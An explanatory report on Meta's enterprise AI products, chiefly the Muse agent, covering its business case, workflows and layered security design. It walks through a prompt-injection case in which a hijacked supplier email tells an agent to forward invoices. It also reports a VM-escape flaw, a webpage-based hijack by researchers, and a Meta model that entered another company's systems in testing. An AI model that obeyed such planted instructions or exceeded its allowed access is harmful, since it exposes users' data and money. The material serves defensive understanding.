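# Muse, Meta Business Agent, the Muse API and Muse Code in Meta Enterprise Platform

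## What Meta launched in September 2026

Meta Enterprise Platform is the business through which Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sells artificial intelligence (AI) to companies and software developers. Meta launched it on 28 September 2026 with four products. Muse is an agent, a program that carries out tasks such as sending email or booking travel for its user. Meta Business Agent answers a company's customers in Meta's messaging apps. The Muse API gives a company's own software paid access to Meta's language models. Muse Code is an agent that writes and changes software.

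### The announcement of 28 September

Meta announced the launch on its website, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, posted about it on social media the same day. The stated aim was to help businesses use AI to grow (Meta, 2026). Zuckerberg called the unit "the next major pillar of our business", as Dina reported in *“Next major pillar”: Zuckerberg launches Meta Enterprise Platform* (2026). In a longer excerpt, quoted in *Zuckerberg touts ‘significant’ AI opportunities as Meta launches enterprise platform* (Sunil, 2026), he described Meta's models, agents, infrastructure and long dealings with businesses as strengths that few other companies have. The list of four products ended with "and more", which left room for additions.

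Chirantan "CJ" Desai, until then chief executive of the database company MongoDB, took charge of the unit as chief enterprise platform officer and reports directly to Zuckerberg. Desai had earlier led product and engineering at Cloudflare and spent nearly eight years at ServiceNow, in posts including president and chief operating officer, according to *Meta taps MongoDB CEO Desai to drive enterprise AI push* (Varghese and Singh, 2026).

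The announcement also included a statement by Desai that, as with Muse, "security and privacy are built into Meta's enterprise products from the ..." (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta hires MongoDB CEO CJ Desai to lead new enterprise AI business*). This describes an approach to design but does not commit Meta to any particular safeguard, certificate or contract term. At least one of the protections Meta planned for Muse, a mode in which Meta cannot read the contents of the agent's machine, was still months from release. *Meta launches enterprise AI platform to drive business opportunities* (Hutchinson, 2026) attributes some of the statement to Zuckerberg, while Sunil attributes those sentences to Desai.

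The launch-day reports by Deutscher, Dina, Sunil and Reuters give no price for the platform as a whole, no schedule for what would follow and no named customer. Deutscher remarked that Meta had shared few details. There is also some doubt about whether the platform launched that day. Meta wrote that it was starting the platform that day, but more than three weeks later Estrada (2026), in *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind*, still described the September post as an announcement of plans to launch one. Most likely, Meta set up an organisation, appointed its head and gave it products to sell. Nothing in the coverage suggests that a company could have ordered a single package that day.

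### Basic terms

All four products run on language models, which are programs that take in text and compute, piece by piece, what text should follow. A model's maker first trains it by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts very large collections of text well. Running the finished model is called inference. The pieces of text are called tokens. They are often shorter than a word, and a thousand English words come to roughly 1,300 tokens. Providers count tokens to measure customers' usage and calculate their bills.

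An API (application programming interface) is a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. A company's software can use the Muse API to send text to Meta's computers and receive a model's reply without anyone typing into a chat window.

An agent is a language model connected to software that can carry out actions. The model writes the next step, such as a search or a message, and the software performs it and returns the result. This cycle repeats until the task is complete. Older customer-service bots follow prewritten rules. In Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Enters Enterprise AI Race with New Business Agent*, a Meta spokesperson contrasted such "rule-based automations" with an agent that takes the payment, processes the booking or places the order.

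To do any of this, the agent needs access to other services. Connectors provide that access, letting the agent read or act in a mailbox, a calendar or a shop system. Each connector a firm switches on makes the agent more useful but also increases the damage a mistake can do.

Developers therefore try to confine agents. A sandbox is an environment where a program can run without access to anything outside, except what the operator allows. A virtual machine can serve as a sandbox. It is a computer that exists as software, with its own operating system, memory and files. Many virtual machines can run on one physical machine without access to each other's contents.

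Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions to an agent in the material it reads. For example, a firm's agent might sort incoming mail that includes a message with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The model receives its owner's request and the stranger's message as one sequence of tokens, and nothing reliably marks where the owner's instructions end and the message's content begins, so the agent may send the invoices. A sandbox limits how far the harm can spread, but it does not prevent the attack on its own because the owner has given the agent access to the mailbox.

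### Four products for different users

The products predated the platform's announcement on 28 September. Meta released Muse on 8 September, and Muse Code dates from August, according to Deutscher. Telecompaper's *Meta to launch Enterprise Platform incorporating Muse AI and B2B messaging agent* describes the platform as combining Meta Business Agent, an existing service, with the other three. Meta at first offered Business Agent for free, with paid subscriptions planned within months. The models behind the Muse API had been coming out since April, and the newest at the time, Muse Spark 1.3, appeared in early September. On 29 September, Meta added Muse for Small Business, a version of the agent that connects to a small firm's accounts and tools.

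Meta calls its agent Muse and gives its language models longer names, such as Muse Spark and Muse Wonder. The "Muse AI" mentioned in Sunil's article, which Meta launched earlier in the year, was a model. Meta launched the agent months later.

What really separates the four is who gives the instructions and who is on the receiving end. An imaginary online clothes shop could use all of them:

- The owner asks Muse to go through the mailbox, find the unpaid invoices and draft reminders. Muse works for the person or firm that owns it, inside accounts that the owner has connected.
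- A shopper writes on WhatsApp late in the evening to ask whether a jacket comes in a larger size. Business Agent replies on the shop's behalf, using the shop's catalogue.
- The shop's website sends the details of every new garment to a Muse model through the API and gets back a product description. The API serves the firm's own software, and the firm decides what to build around it.
- The programmer who looks after the website asks Muse Code to repair a fault in the checkout. It plans the change, edits the files and runs commands to see whether the repair works.

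A firm can use the same distinction to predict where problems will arise. Muse's errors affect the firm's own affairs. For example, it might send a payment reminder to a client who has already paid. Business Agent talks to strangers, some of whom will try to trick it, and if it promises a refund that the shop does not offer, the customer sees the promise before anyone at the shop does. A firm that builds on the API has to supply many of the checks itself. Muse Code's mistakes are probably the easiest to catch in time, because a programmer can read a change before it goes live, although a command that deletes files does immediate harm.

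In practice, the products are less clearly separated than in the shop example. Deutscher describes Business Agent as a WhatsApp chatbot with a simpler feature set than the others, while Foroudian (2026), in *Meta Enterprise Platform Facilitates Business Automation*, adds Messenger and Instagram and says it books appointments and sorts promising customers from idle ones. Zuckerberg gave it a still broader role, introducing it in remarks quoted in *Meta challenges OpenAI with global launch of AI business agents* as an agent "to talk to customers and help run your operation". Larger companies can also use the Business Agent Platform, a set of tools for building custom agents and linking them to hundreds of outside systems, including Shopify for online shops and Zendesk for customer support. A retailer that wants to automate its returns could plausibly start with either this platform or the API,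 and the September announcement offered little guidance on which to choose.

### Why Meta wants to sell to companies

In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue. Meta's apps earned another $1.1 billion from other sources, mainly paid WhatsApp messages and subscriptions. This other revenue grew 59% in a year, but from a very small base.

On the earnings call of 21 October, Zuckerberg explained why Meta had created the new unit under Desai. He argued that training a model is a large fixed cost, so a company that has paid it and owns a leading model should take on as much high-margin inference as it can. He named the API and Muse Code as outlets for Muse Wonder, the stronger model that Meta released in October, and for the models after it. 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial website, contains an abridged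 translation of the call that preserves his argument but not necessarily his exact words.

The arithmetic is simple. Let F be the cost of training, p the price of a million tokens, c the cost of producing them, and N the number of millions sold. The profit is

N × (p − c) − F.

F stays the same however much Meta sells. For example, if training cost $1 billion and each million tokens left a margin of $2 (both figures are invented), Meta would recover the training cost after 500 trillion tokens, and the margin on any further tokens would be profit. Meta has to train models for Muse and its own apps anyway, so outside customers would be helping to pay for that training.

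Paying companies look especially attractive to Meta because most people use the consumer version of Muse for free, while each task consumes computing power. Zuckerberg expects to earn the money back through subscriptions and commissions that merchants pay on purchases. He also said that Meta aims to make Muse ten times more computationally efficient within a year. API customers, by contrast, pay according to their usage from the start.

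The formula leaves out several things that affect how well the argument holds. Training is a fixed cost for one model, but Meta keeps training new ones, and Zuckerberg said on the same call that a larger successor to Muse Wonder was already in development. Meta therefore incurs F again with each generation and may have little time to recover it. Computing capacity is a harder problem. A token sold to a company costs little more than electricity if Meta has spare chips, but when chips are scarce it displaces one that Muse or the advertising system could have used. 东方财富网 gives heavy computing costs as the reason Meta had not yet released Muse worldwide, which suggests that spare capacity was not plentiful in October. Zuckerberg also called this business high-margin, but the published accounts cannot confirm that because the unit was only three days old when the quarter closed.

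Meta's spending explains some of the urgency. Its capital expenditure, which goes mostly on servers, data centres and networks, rose to $34.9 billion in the quarter from $19.4 billion a year earlier, and the company expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion in the whole of 2026. Gerut reported in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026) that free cash flow, the cash left after such investment, fell from $10.6 billion to minus $2.1 billion over the same twelve months. Meta (2026) reported operating income of $13.0 billion, 37% less than a year before. A legal settlement over the safety of young users, rather than AI, caused that fall. Without the charge, operating income would have risen to $22.9 billion.

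On the same call, Susan Li, the chief financial officer, argued that established suppliers of business software do not have the market "locked down", since some of its leading companies did not exist a few years ago and became leaders by investing heavily in models, as Meta has done. Estrada reports that Meta intends to make money from subscriptions, usage-based API fees and messaging. Li hoped for a recurring source of income besides advertising but expected it to take several years, and said further investment would depend on "demonstrated customer demand". Zuckerberg thought the platform's growth was hard to predict. According to 东方财富网's summary of the call, Meta's AI business may begin to add revenue in 2027, with large-scale sales coming later.

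## What the Muse agent does for a business

Muse takes a request in ordinary words, works out the steps and carries them out, stopping for the user's approval before it sends, buys or publishes anything. How useful it is to a business depends largely on what it can read, such as the mailbox, the shop system and the accounting records. Handling the clothes shop's unpaid invoices is a good first example because it involves nearly every part of this process.

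### One task from request to report

The owner opens the Muse app, or a chat with Muse in WhatsApp, and writes that every invoice more than 30 days late needs a reminder. Meta's launch announcement, *Introducing Muse*, says in general terms that Muse then develops a plan with the user, carries the work forward on its own, and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval. For the invoices, the plan might be to list the late ones, check whether any payments have arrived since, look up earlier emails to each client and draft the reminders.

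Muse then reads the invoices through a connector to the accounting software and the emails through a connector to the mailbox. The owner chooses whether Muse may only read email or also send it. With read-only access, Muse can prepare the reminders, but the owner has to send them.

Muse can use the browser on its cloud computer to get information that isn't available through a connector. For example, if a client shows payment status only on its supplier website, Muse can open the site and fill in the forms. This is less reliable than a connector, which returns the amount due in a labelled field, because the model has to find the figure on a page whose layout may change.

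An agent with its own computer can also write a short program and run it. For 200 invoices, a program that compares dates and adds up totals is more reliable than a language model doing the arithmetic itself. Muse Spark, the model behind the agent, can write code, but Meta's announcement mentions only the browser, and it is unclear how often Muse does this work by writing programs.

Muse asks the shop owner before sending an email or making a purchase. According to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026), a separate component called Sentinel enforces this by distinguishing permission to read from permission to write, letting low-risk steps through and stopping for anything consequential. The owner can catch errors that are visible in a draft, such as a wrong name or an amount that looks off, but not an invoice that Muse never found. An owner with thirty reminders to approve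 on a busy morning also may not read them all.

Muse then sends the approved reminders and reports back. A language model writes this report, so it can be wrong. Meta promises an audit trail of everything the agent has done and plans to do, and an owner can check there or in the mailbox's sent folder to see whether a particular reminder went out.

Muse can pay for purchases through Link, a Stripe service that generates a single-use card number to keep the real one hidden. A shop could have Muse reorder packaging this way, with the owner's approval.

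### Skills, subagents and scheduled jobs

A skill is a set of written instructions for using a connected service or doing a certain kind of job. The agent reads it when a task requires it. A skill for a shop system might explain which report holds net sales and where refunds appear. Without it, the agent has to work this out from the data and may count refunded orders as income. *Meta gives small businesses an AI agent that knows their work* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Muse for Small Business adds both skills and connectors. The article names many of the connectors but none of the skills, so it is hard to judge how much know-how Meta has supplied.

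Muse may well use subagents, which are helper copies of an agent that work in parallel on parts of a task. This is an inference from the abilities of the Muse Spark model, as Meta's launch announcement doesn't mention subagents. A blog post by WaveSpeed, a vendor of AI services, describes Muse Spark planning a family holiday, with one copy drafting the itinerary, another comparing destinations and a third looking for activities for children. A shop could split a monthly review the same way, with one copy on advertising, one on orders and one on the accounts. The work finishes sooner but probably uses more tokens, because each copy reads its own material. The copies can also make inconsistent assumptions, for instance about whether the week starts on Sunday or Monday.

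The evidence for scheduled jobs is better. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. In *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, Radochia (2026) had it collect news on chosen subjects every couple of hours and search eBay for vintage electronics twice a day. A business might schedule a morning list of emails that need an answer or a Friday check for unusual expenses. But a mistake in the instructions repeats with every run. If the expense check leaves out one of the firm's two credit cards, it will miss that card every Friday until somebody notices.

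Muse also remembers details from earlier conversations and makes unprompted suggestions. It keeps long-term preferences and commitments in a "Memory" document, which the user can edit but not switch off completely, according to ClawBeat's *Meta's Muse Is Better at Surveilling Than Helping Me* (2026), a summary of a WIRED review. This is mostly convenient for a business, because the owner doesn't have to explain every week that wholesale orders belong in a separate total, but someone should occasionally check the document for outdated facts.

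### Muse for Small Business

The version for small firms is the same agent with more connections. It can read analytics from a firm's Instagram professional account, Facebook Pages and Meta ad accounts. These accounts give Muse information about what the firm sells, how it presents itself and what customers ask.

The other connectors link to outside services. Besides Shopify, Pogorelec lists Stripe for payments, Intuit QuickBooks for accounts, Slack for staff messages and Canva for design. Foroudian (2026), in *Meta Muse for Small Business Automates Operations*, adds Notion, Asana, Box and Dropbox for documents and projects, Figma for design, Zoom and Granola for meetings, and Klaviyo and HighLevel for marketing. Firms can also attach custom connectors for services that Meta does not cover. Cross (2026) reports in *Meta Muse for Small Business Links Shopify and Stripe* that outside software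 vendors can build these. A firm that installs a vendor's connector has to trust that vendor as well as Meta.

Meta's examples of what an owner might ask for are fairly modest:

- a growth plan drafted from sales, campaigns and social media activity
- a review of the firm's finances that looks for unusual expenses
- an analysis of which advertisements and posts are working, followed by a draft of a new campaign
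- a list of emails that need a response, with first drafts of the replies

Each of these tasks produces a document or a draft, and the owner decides what to do with it. Meta says that Muse will not publish, send or spend anything without approval. Owners can also set much broader goals, such as Foroudian's examples of "run my business" and "find new customers". The listed tasks don't support a promise that large. Running a business takes more than a growth plan, and includes work such as negotiating a lease and dealing with lost parcels.

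### A weekly review of advertising, step by step

Suppose the clothes shop advertises on Instagram and Facebook, and the owner writes, "Every Monday, compare last week's ad spending with sales and suggest a budget change if one makes sense." The steps below apply Meta's description of the agent's cycle to this request, and the figures are invented.

| Step | Where | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the request as a Monday job | Muse | Changes only Muse's own schedule |
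| 2. Fetch spending and resulting sales for each campaign | Meta ad account | Reads |
| 3. Fetch orders and refunds | Shopify | Reads |
| 4. Fetch the cost of the goods sold | QuickBooks | Reads |
| 5. Calculate the return on each campaign | Muse's cloud computer | Changes nothing outside Muse |
| 6. Send the owner a report and a proposal | Muse app or WhatsApp | Changes nothing in the shop's accounts |
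| 7. Wait for the owner's answer | Muse app or WhatsApp | Changes nothing |
| 8. Set the new budgets, if the owner agrees | Meta ad account | **Changes what the shop spends** |
| 9. Read the budgets back and confirm them | Meta ad account | Reads |

Last week the shop spent $300 on a campaign for coats, which brought in $1,500 of sales, and $200 on a campaign for T-shirts, which brought in $420. QuickBooks shows that after paying for the goods the shop keeps 40% of the price. If m is that margin, S the sales from a campaign and A the spending on it, the campaign earns

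m × S − A.

The coats earned $300 (0.4 × 1,500 − 300), and the T-shirts lost $32 (0.4 × 420 − 200 = −32). A campaign breaks even when S/A, its sales per dollar of advertising, equals 1/m, which is 2.5 here. The ratio was 5 for the coats and 2.1 for the T-shirts.

Muse therefore proposes moving $100 a week from T-shirts to coats, keeping the total at $500. If T-shirt sales fall in proportion to spending, that campaign's loss shrinks from $32 to $16. The extra $100 on coats pays for itself if it brings in at least $250 of new sales. If it generates sales at the same rate as the first $300, it brings in $500, and the whole change improves the week's result by $116.

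The owner has good reasons to question this before answering. The second batch of people who see the coat advertisement may be less interested than the first, and the 5 to 1 figure is an average, which is a poor guide to what the next hundred dollars will bring in. The T-shirt result also rests on only 14 orders ($420 at $30 each), and three more would have put the campaign slightly above break-even. The sales figures also depend on their source, because Meta's ad account credits sales to advertisements by Meta's own rules, while Shopify records every order, including those from people who would have bought a coat anyway. A careful report would show both figures and recommend a cut only after several weeks of data.

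Meta sells the advertisements, measures their results and supplies the agent that recommends the spending. Nothing suggests that Muse favours higher budgets, but a proposal to raise the total budget deserves closer scrutiny than one that moves money between campaigns.

Step 8 is the only step that affects the shop's spending. It works only if the ad connector supports budget changes and the owner has allowed them. Otherwise, the owner types two numbers into Ads Manager, Meta's tool for running advertisements. This takes a minute and is probably better for the first few weeks anyway. Cross reports that campaigns Muse creates arrive paused in Ads Manager, and a person has to switch them on. That safeguard doesn't cover budget changes to a campaign that is already running, so the owner relies on the approval in step 7.

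### Plans, limits and countries

Muse is free for most uses. Constantin, citing Axios, reported at launch that the two paid plans cost $20 and $100 a month. Radochia reports that the $20 plan allows 500 million tokens a week and the $100 plan allows 3 billion. A customer who used the full allowance on either plan would pay about a cent or less per million tokens.

Agents use tokens quickly because the model typically rereads the accumulated material at every step. A job with 50 steps and an average of 40,000 tokens of material would use 2 million tokens, so the $20 plan's half a billion would cover about 250 such jobs a week. Radochia's news digests, eBay searches and mailbox work used about 6% of the free weekly allowance per day, or 42% over a full week. A weekly advertising review would probably fit in the free plan too, at least while Meta keeps the allowance at its opening level.

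Muse launched in the United States on 8 September and in Canada the same month. *Meta Launches Muse in UK With 18-and-Over Access* (Cole, 2026) reports that it opened to adults in Britain in late November. It opened across the European Union on 7 December. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) describes the same arrangement of free use and paid plans there, with local shopping and travel partners to follow. The agent still ran on Muse Spark, not the stronger Muse Wonder.

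The European launch was aimed at consumers. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) uses a ski weekend in the French Alps and handmade gifts from Berlin's Christmas markets as examples. A European firm should check that the business connectors it needs work in its country before relying on them.

### How well Muse performs

Radochia's week is the most useful test for a business owner because it involved repeated jobs. The first eBay list was poor, with items in bad condition or not quite what Radochia collects. After Radochia asked for only new or excellent items at fixed prices, with the newest listings first, the search "worked perfectly" and replaced about half an hour of searching each evening. In the mailbox, Muse found an important message that Radochia had missed and kept track of which messages still needed an answer. Radochia would pay $20 a month but couldn't think of a use intense enough to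 justify $100.

The same rate of first-attempt failure would matter more in a business. A bad eBay list is harmless and obvious to anyone who knows the subject, but an advertising report with the wrong refunds looks just like a correct one. The owner would therefore need to check the early reports against the original figures.

WIRED's reviewer, in ClawBeat's summary, found that Muse navigated websites accurately and made fewer errors than earlier agents. It could change complicated orders on shopping sites and find local bargains on Facebook Marketplace. The reviewer complained that it constantly asked for more personal data, which explains the review's headline about surveillance. A business owner may face similar pressure to add more connections, since each request sounds reasonable by itself. A Lenny's Newsletter review covered calendars, personal goals, a family newsletter and shopping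 in the browser, and praised the design for ordinary users, according to ClawBeat's *Muse review* (2026). Bell (2026), in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse*, also found very little to learn before starting.

These are impressions from individual users, mostly of household errands. They suggest that Muse is easy to use and competent in a browser, but provide little evidence of how often it reconciles a month of Stripe payments correctly. In its launch announcement, Meta credits Muse with selling a car for more and lowering a bill, but gives no success rates.

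Grush (2026) argues in *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse* that an agent with deeper control of a user's apps, working around the clock, has more chances to make mistakes and create security problems. Requiring approval before each sensitive action partly addresses this concern, but it doesn't prevent errors in what Muse reads and summarises, which can lead an owner to approve the wrong thing.

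Others doubt there is much demand. Moore (2026) calls the agent's designers people "who don't do real work" in the full headline of *Mark Zuckerberg's Muse personal AI agent is a work accessory*. When the small-business version appeared, Hale (2026) asked in the headline of *Meta targets SMBs with Muse AI that can run your business* whether anyone would need it.

Many small firms may not need Muse. Shopify reports sales and QuickBooks reports expenses, and an owner with one campaign and a dozen orders a week can see how things are going without help. Muse is more useful when the information is spread across several services, as in the advertising review, and nobody has time to put it together. If that review takes 45 minutes by hand and 10 minutes to check when Muse prepares it, the owner saves about two and a half hours a month. The subscription price matters little compared with the access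 Muse needs to the firm's accounts and the harm an unnoticed error could do.

### Larger companies

As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have released a centrally administered version of Muse for large companies. Such a version would let one department create and close employees' accounts, decide which connectors they may use, set approval rules and inspect the records. Currently, each user has a separate virtual machine, chooses the connections and approves the actions. A firm with 200 employees would therefore have 200 agents, each with its own permissions. If an employee resigned, the firm would have no obvious way to cut off that person's agent except by closing their access to each connected service.

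This is somewhat at odds with Hutchinson's description of the platform's launch, at which Meta offered businesses its agents for internal functions and operations. A large company that wants central control has to use the Business Agent Platform instead or build its own agent on the Muse API.

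## How Muse is isolated and supervised

A firm that connects its mailbox, shop system and accounts to Muse relies on Meta to limit the harm when the agent makes a mistake or someone tricks it. Meta described its approach on launch day in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). Sheasha, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI unit, accepts that any such agent will make mistakes and will sometimes be attacked through the data it reads. Meta's engineers therefore chose to "assume the agent may be under attack and limit the potential damage". Sheasha adds that staff had been giving Muse access to their own inboxes and calendars since early 2026, and that this "didn't always work out as planned".

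Meta trained the model to recognise prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Software around the model provides the rest of the protection, and should still work when the model follows those hidden instructions.

### The virtual machine and the runtime cell

Each user gets a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud, called the Muse Secure VM. It runs Linux, has a browser and enough storage and processing power for real work, and holds the user's files, conversations and credentials. Muse does send some data out of the machine to the language model, and some to Meta as telemetry, which is information about how the software is running.

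Meta adds a second boundary inside each virtual machine, creating what Sheasha describes as "two isolated security domains on one box". One domain, the runtime cell, contains the agent's software, the user's working files and every tool that Muse runs. The cell is a container, a partition that gives programs their own files and network connection but shares the core of the operating system with the rest of the machine. This makes it a weaker barrier than the virtual machine around it.

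A program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. The cell has its own file system, separate from the one with the more sensitive data. Meta also blocks some of the requests that programs normally make to the operating system and withholds powers such as reconfiguring the network.

Sheasha confirms that Muse writes and compiles its own code and runs subagents. It does this work in the cell. If Muse wrote a program to add up the clothes shop's invoices and a bug made it delete every file it could find, the shop would lose the working copies on the cloud machine, but the program couldn't reach the stored key to the accounting system. The cell also takes in all the untrusted material, such as web pages, attachments and mail from strangers, so Meta keeps the security services outside it.

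### Credentials, classifiers and Sentinel

Muse needs to use the shop's accounts without knowing the passwords. Columbus (2026), in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*, explains that the credentials for connected services sit in the user's virtual machine but outside the cell, in a separate store. The agent works with stand-ins, which the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi calls surrogate tokens. A request for last week's orders would go roughly like this:

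1. Muse, inside the cell, writes the request and attaches the stand-in for the shop's key.
2. Sentinel, outside the cell, checks whether to allow the request.
3. Sentinel replaces the stand-in with the real key as the request leaves the machine.
4. The shop system returns the orders, and Muse reads them in the cell.

If Muse reveals its passwords in response to a hostile email, the attacker should get only stand-ins that don't work anywhere else. The single-use card numbers that Muse pays with follow the same principle. But Meta hides only the real credentials, so Muse can still read everything in a mailbox that its owner has connected, and can misuse that access if manipulated.

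Another service outside the cell runs a separate set of models and classifiers. A classifier is a program that sorts its input into categories, in this case perhaps "harmless" and "probable prompt injection". These models and classifiers check both the language model's input and its output, so they might detect a hidden instruction in an email, or detect from the model's response that it is about to follow one. They also check for dangerous uses of the model by its own user.

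Classifiers miss some attacks and wrongly flag some harmless messages. Because attacks are rare, even a low rate of wrong flags can produce more false alarms than correct ones. In an invented example, Muse reads 10,000 messages, 10 of which contain a hidden instruction. If the classifiers catch 95% of attacks and wrongly flag 1% of harmless messages, they raise 9 or 10 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. If Meta makes them less sensitive, so that they wrongly flag only 0.1% of harmless messages, the false alarms fall to about 10, but the classifiers might then catch only 8 of the attacks. Meta does not appear to have published the real rates.

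Sentinel is the last check before anything leaves the machine. According to Sheasha, every interaction with the outside world passes through it, and the agent can't override it. Columbus describes it as a process outside the cell that approves connector actions and network access. Sentinel can allow a step, refuse it or refer it to the user. According to Mathrubhumi, it stops Muse at actions such as transferring money, completing a purchase and sending an email.

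How Sentinel decides is less clear. Mathrubhumi calls it a secondary agent, which suggests that a language model judges each action, while Columbus calls it a "process", which could just as well follow fixed rules. The difference matters for security because a rule requiring approval for every outgoing email applies however an attack is worded, while a model that judges whether an email looks risky can be wrong. Sentinel may well combine the two.

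### A supplier's email with a hidden instruction

Suppose a fraudster takes over the mailbox of the clothes shop's fabric supplier and sends the shop an ordinary-looking message about delivery dates. The message contains a hidden instruction for any AI agent to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The shop's owner then asks Muse to go through the morning's mail.

| Layer | What it should do | What happens if it fails |
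|---|---|---|
| The model's training | Make Muse ignore the hidden line | Muse prepares to forward the invoices |
| Classifiers | Flag the email or Muse's response to it | Muse tries to send the invoices |
| **Sentinel** | **Stop the message and ask the owner** | **The fraudster receives ten invoices** |
| Credential store | Keep the mailbox key from Muse | The fraudster may be able to open the mailbox directly |
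| Virtual machine | Confine the damage to this user | Other users' data is at risk |

Meta relies on Sentinel to stop the invoices from leaving, since it treats sending an email as a high-risk action. The owner should see a request to send ten attachments to an unfamiliar address and refuse it. If the owner approves it by mistake, or Sentinel fails to request approval, the fraudster gets the invoices and learns who the shop's clients are and what each of them owes, which is enough to make convincing false payment demands. The credential store and the virtual machine only prevent the theft from leading to something worse.

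If an owner gives Muse read-only access to the mailbox, Muse loses the simplest way to send the invoices. It could still reach the web through its browser, which is one reason Sentinel has to control network access as well as connectors.

It is tempting to multiply the failure rates of the layers. Suppose that, in separate tests, the model obeys 5% of hidden instructions, the classifiers miss 10% and owners wrongly approve 10% of the resulting requests. If the failures were independent, the share of attacks that succeed would be

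0.05 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.0005,

or one in 2,000. But an instruction that is good enough to fool one language model is probably more likely than average to get past a classifier too. If the classifiers miss half of the instructions that fool the model, the result is 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.0025, or one in 400. The layers still help, but by much less than the first calculation suggests.

Sentinel is poorly suited to stopping another version of this attack. The hidden text might tell Muse that the supplier has changed banks, and Muse might copy the fraudster's account number into a list of payments due. Nothing leaves the machine at that point. When the owner later approves the payment, the supplier's name and the amount are correct. As with other invoice fraud, the shop can protect itself by calling a number it already has to confirm new bank details.

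### The bug bounty and Meta's own testing

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report security flaws to the company. Meta ran a private one for Muse before the launch and opened it to everyone on 8 September. Sheasha says the maximum reward is $300,000, with up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the $300,000 reward is for escaping from the virtual machine and is the highest payout on Meta's bug bounty website.

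The amounts indicate which failures Meta considers most serious, and $130,000 for an attack on a single user is a sign that it takes prompt injection seriously. They don't show how secure Muse is. It would help to know how many researchers tried, how many succeeded and how quickly Meta fixed what they found, but Meta does not appear to have published these numbers. Sheasha also mentions extensive internal use and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

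Pogorelec (2026), in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*, reports that Meta trained Muse Wonder, its stronger model, not to share private information without permission, and that the company recommends human confirmation before any irreversible action. Meta promised a full report with more safety evaluations. The Muse agent still ran on Muse Spark in early December, so even good results for Muse Wonder would be only indirect evidence about the agent. Meta confirmed in August 2026 that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, according to Cyber Daily's *O for a muse of fire* (2026).

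### Flaws in the isolation

Koebler's report concerns the outer boundary between a user's virtual machine and the rest of Meta. In the weeks before the launch, Meta's engineers found several flaws there. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user reach sensitive internal databases, according to a source at Meta and internal documents. The problem was serious enough to reach Zuckerberg. According to an internal post, repair work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before Muse came out, and involved a "handful of weeks and weekends" of effort.

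The source complained of "half-baked protections being rushed out to enable the launch" and claimed that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. These claims come from one anonymous person, but the internal post confirms the repair work. Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch isn't necessarily unusual. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private.

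More flaws came to light in September. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who formerly worked at NASA and the National Security Agency, showed that malicious software already running on a user's Mac could take control of Muse through its new Mac app. In his demonstration, a hijacked session obtained the location of a linked iPhone. Meta fixed the app within a day. Columbus notes that the flaw did not defeat the protections in the cloud. It still let an attacker control the user's agent, so a firm has to protect the computers and phones from which its staff use Muse, however good the isolation in Meta's data centre is.

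Later that month, an outside researcher reported a flaw through the bounty programme that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. Meta responded by adding a clearer safety warning to Muse, according to Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), which relays reporting by The Information.

The most informative test so far came from the security firm NebuSec, which published its findings on 20 November. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) describes how a malicious web page could extract and alter a user's private conversations and stored memories in Muse without any approval request. The researchers then gained full control of the user's virtual machine, including the credential store, the saved files and Sentinel. They did not reach the shared server or other users' machines from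 there.

NebuSec did this in a laboratory and did not attack real users. The firm reports that Muse's team fixed every weakness before publication. Meta has not publicly confirmed the fixes or commented, and NebuSec's write-up does not establish whether anyone had gained access to users' data before then.

Even with the fixes in place, NebuSec's result affects how far a firm can rely on the design. The credential store and Sentinel are on the same virtual machine as the agent, so anyone who controls the whole machine controls them too. NebuSec got through both of them, but not the outer boundary, which matters more to Meta because it protects millions of other users. The clothes shop's invoices, mailbox key and accounts are all inside that boundary, so the shop depends on the credential store and Sentinel to protect them from a manipulated agent.

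### Failures without an attacker

Muse has also caused problems when nobody was attacking it. Paul (2026) first reported this in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, a Reuters article of 18 November based on more than two dozen internal posts that Meta employees had written since the launch. Many of the posts came from a group where staff report problems to the team that builds the agent.

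Several employees received messages that seemed meant for other people, about a childcare request they had not made or products they had not ordered. One employee, who used Muse to check fishing weather and tides, received the balances of two bank accounts. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse and feared it was sharing someone else's information.

Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, called the examples "isolated incidents". Roberts attributed many of the suspected mix-ups to hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up, and said Meta had already addressed them. Reuters could not establish whether the balances belonged to real people.

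If Roberts is right, the isolation between users worked and Muse generated two false bank balances, down to the cent. That would be better for privacy, but worrying for a business that wants Muse to review its finances. Data crossed a boundary that the whole design depends on if the employees were right. Meta could probably determine which account is correct by comparing the messages with its records, but it has not published such a comparison.

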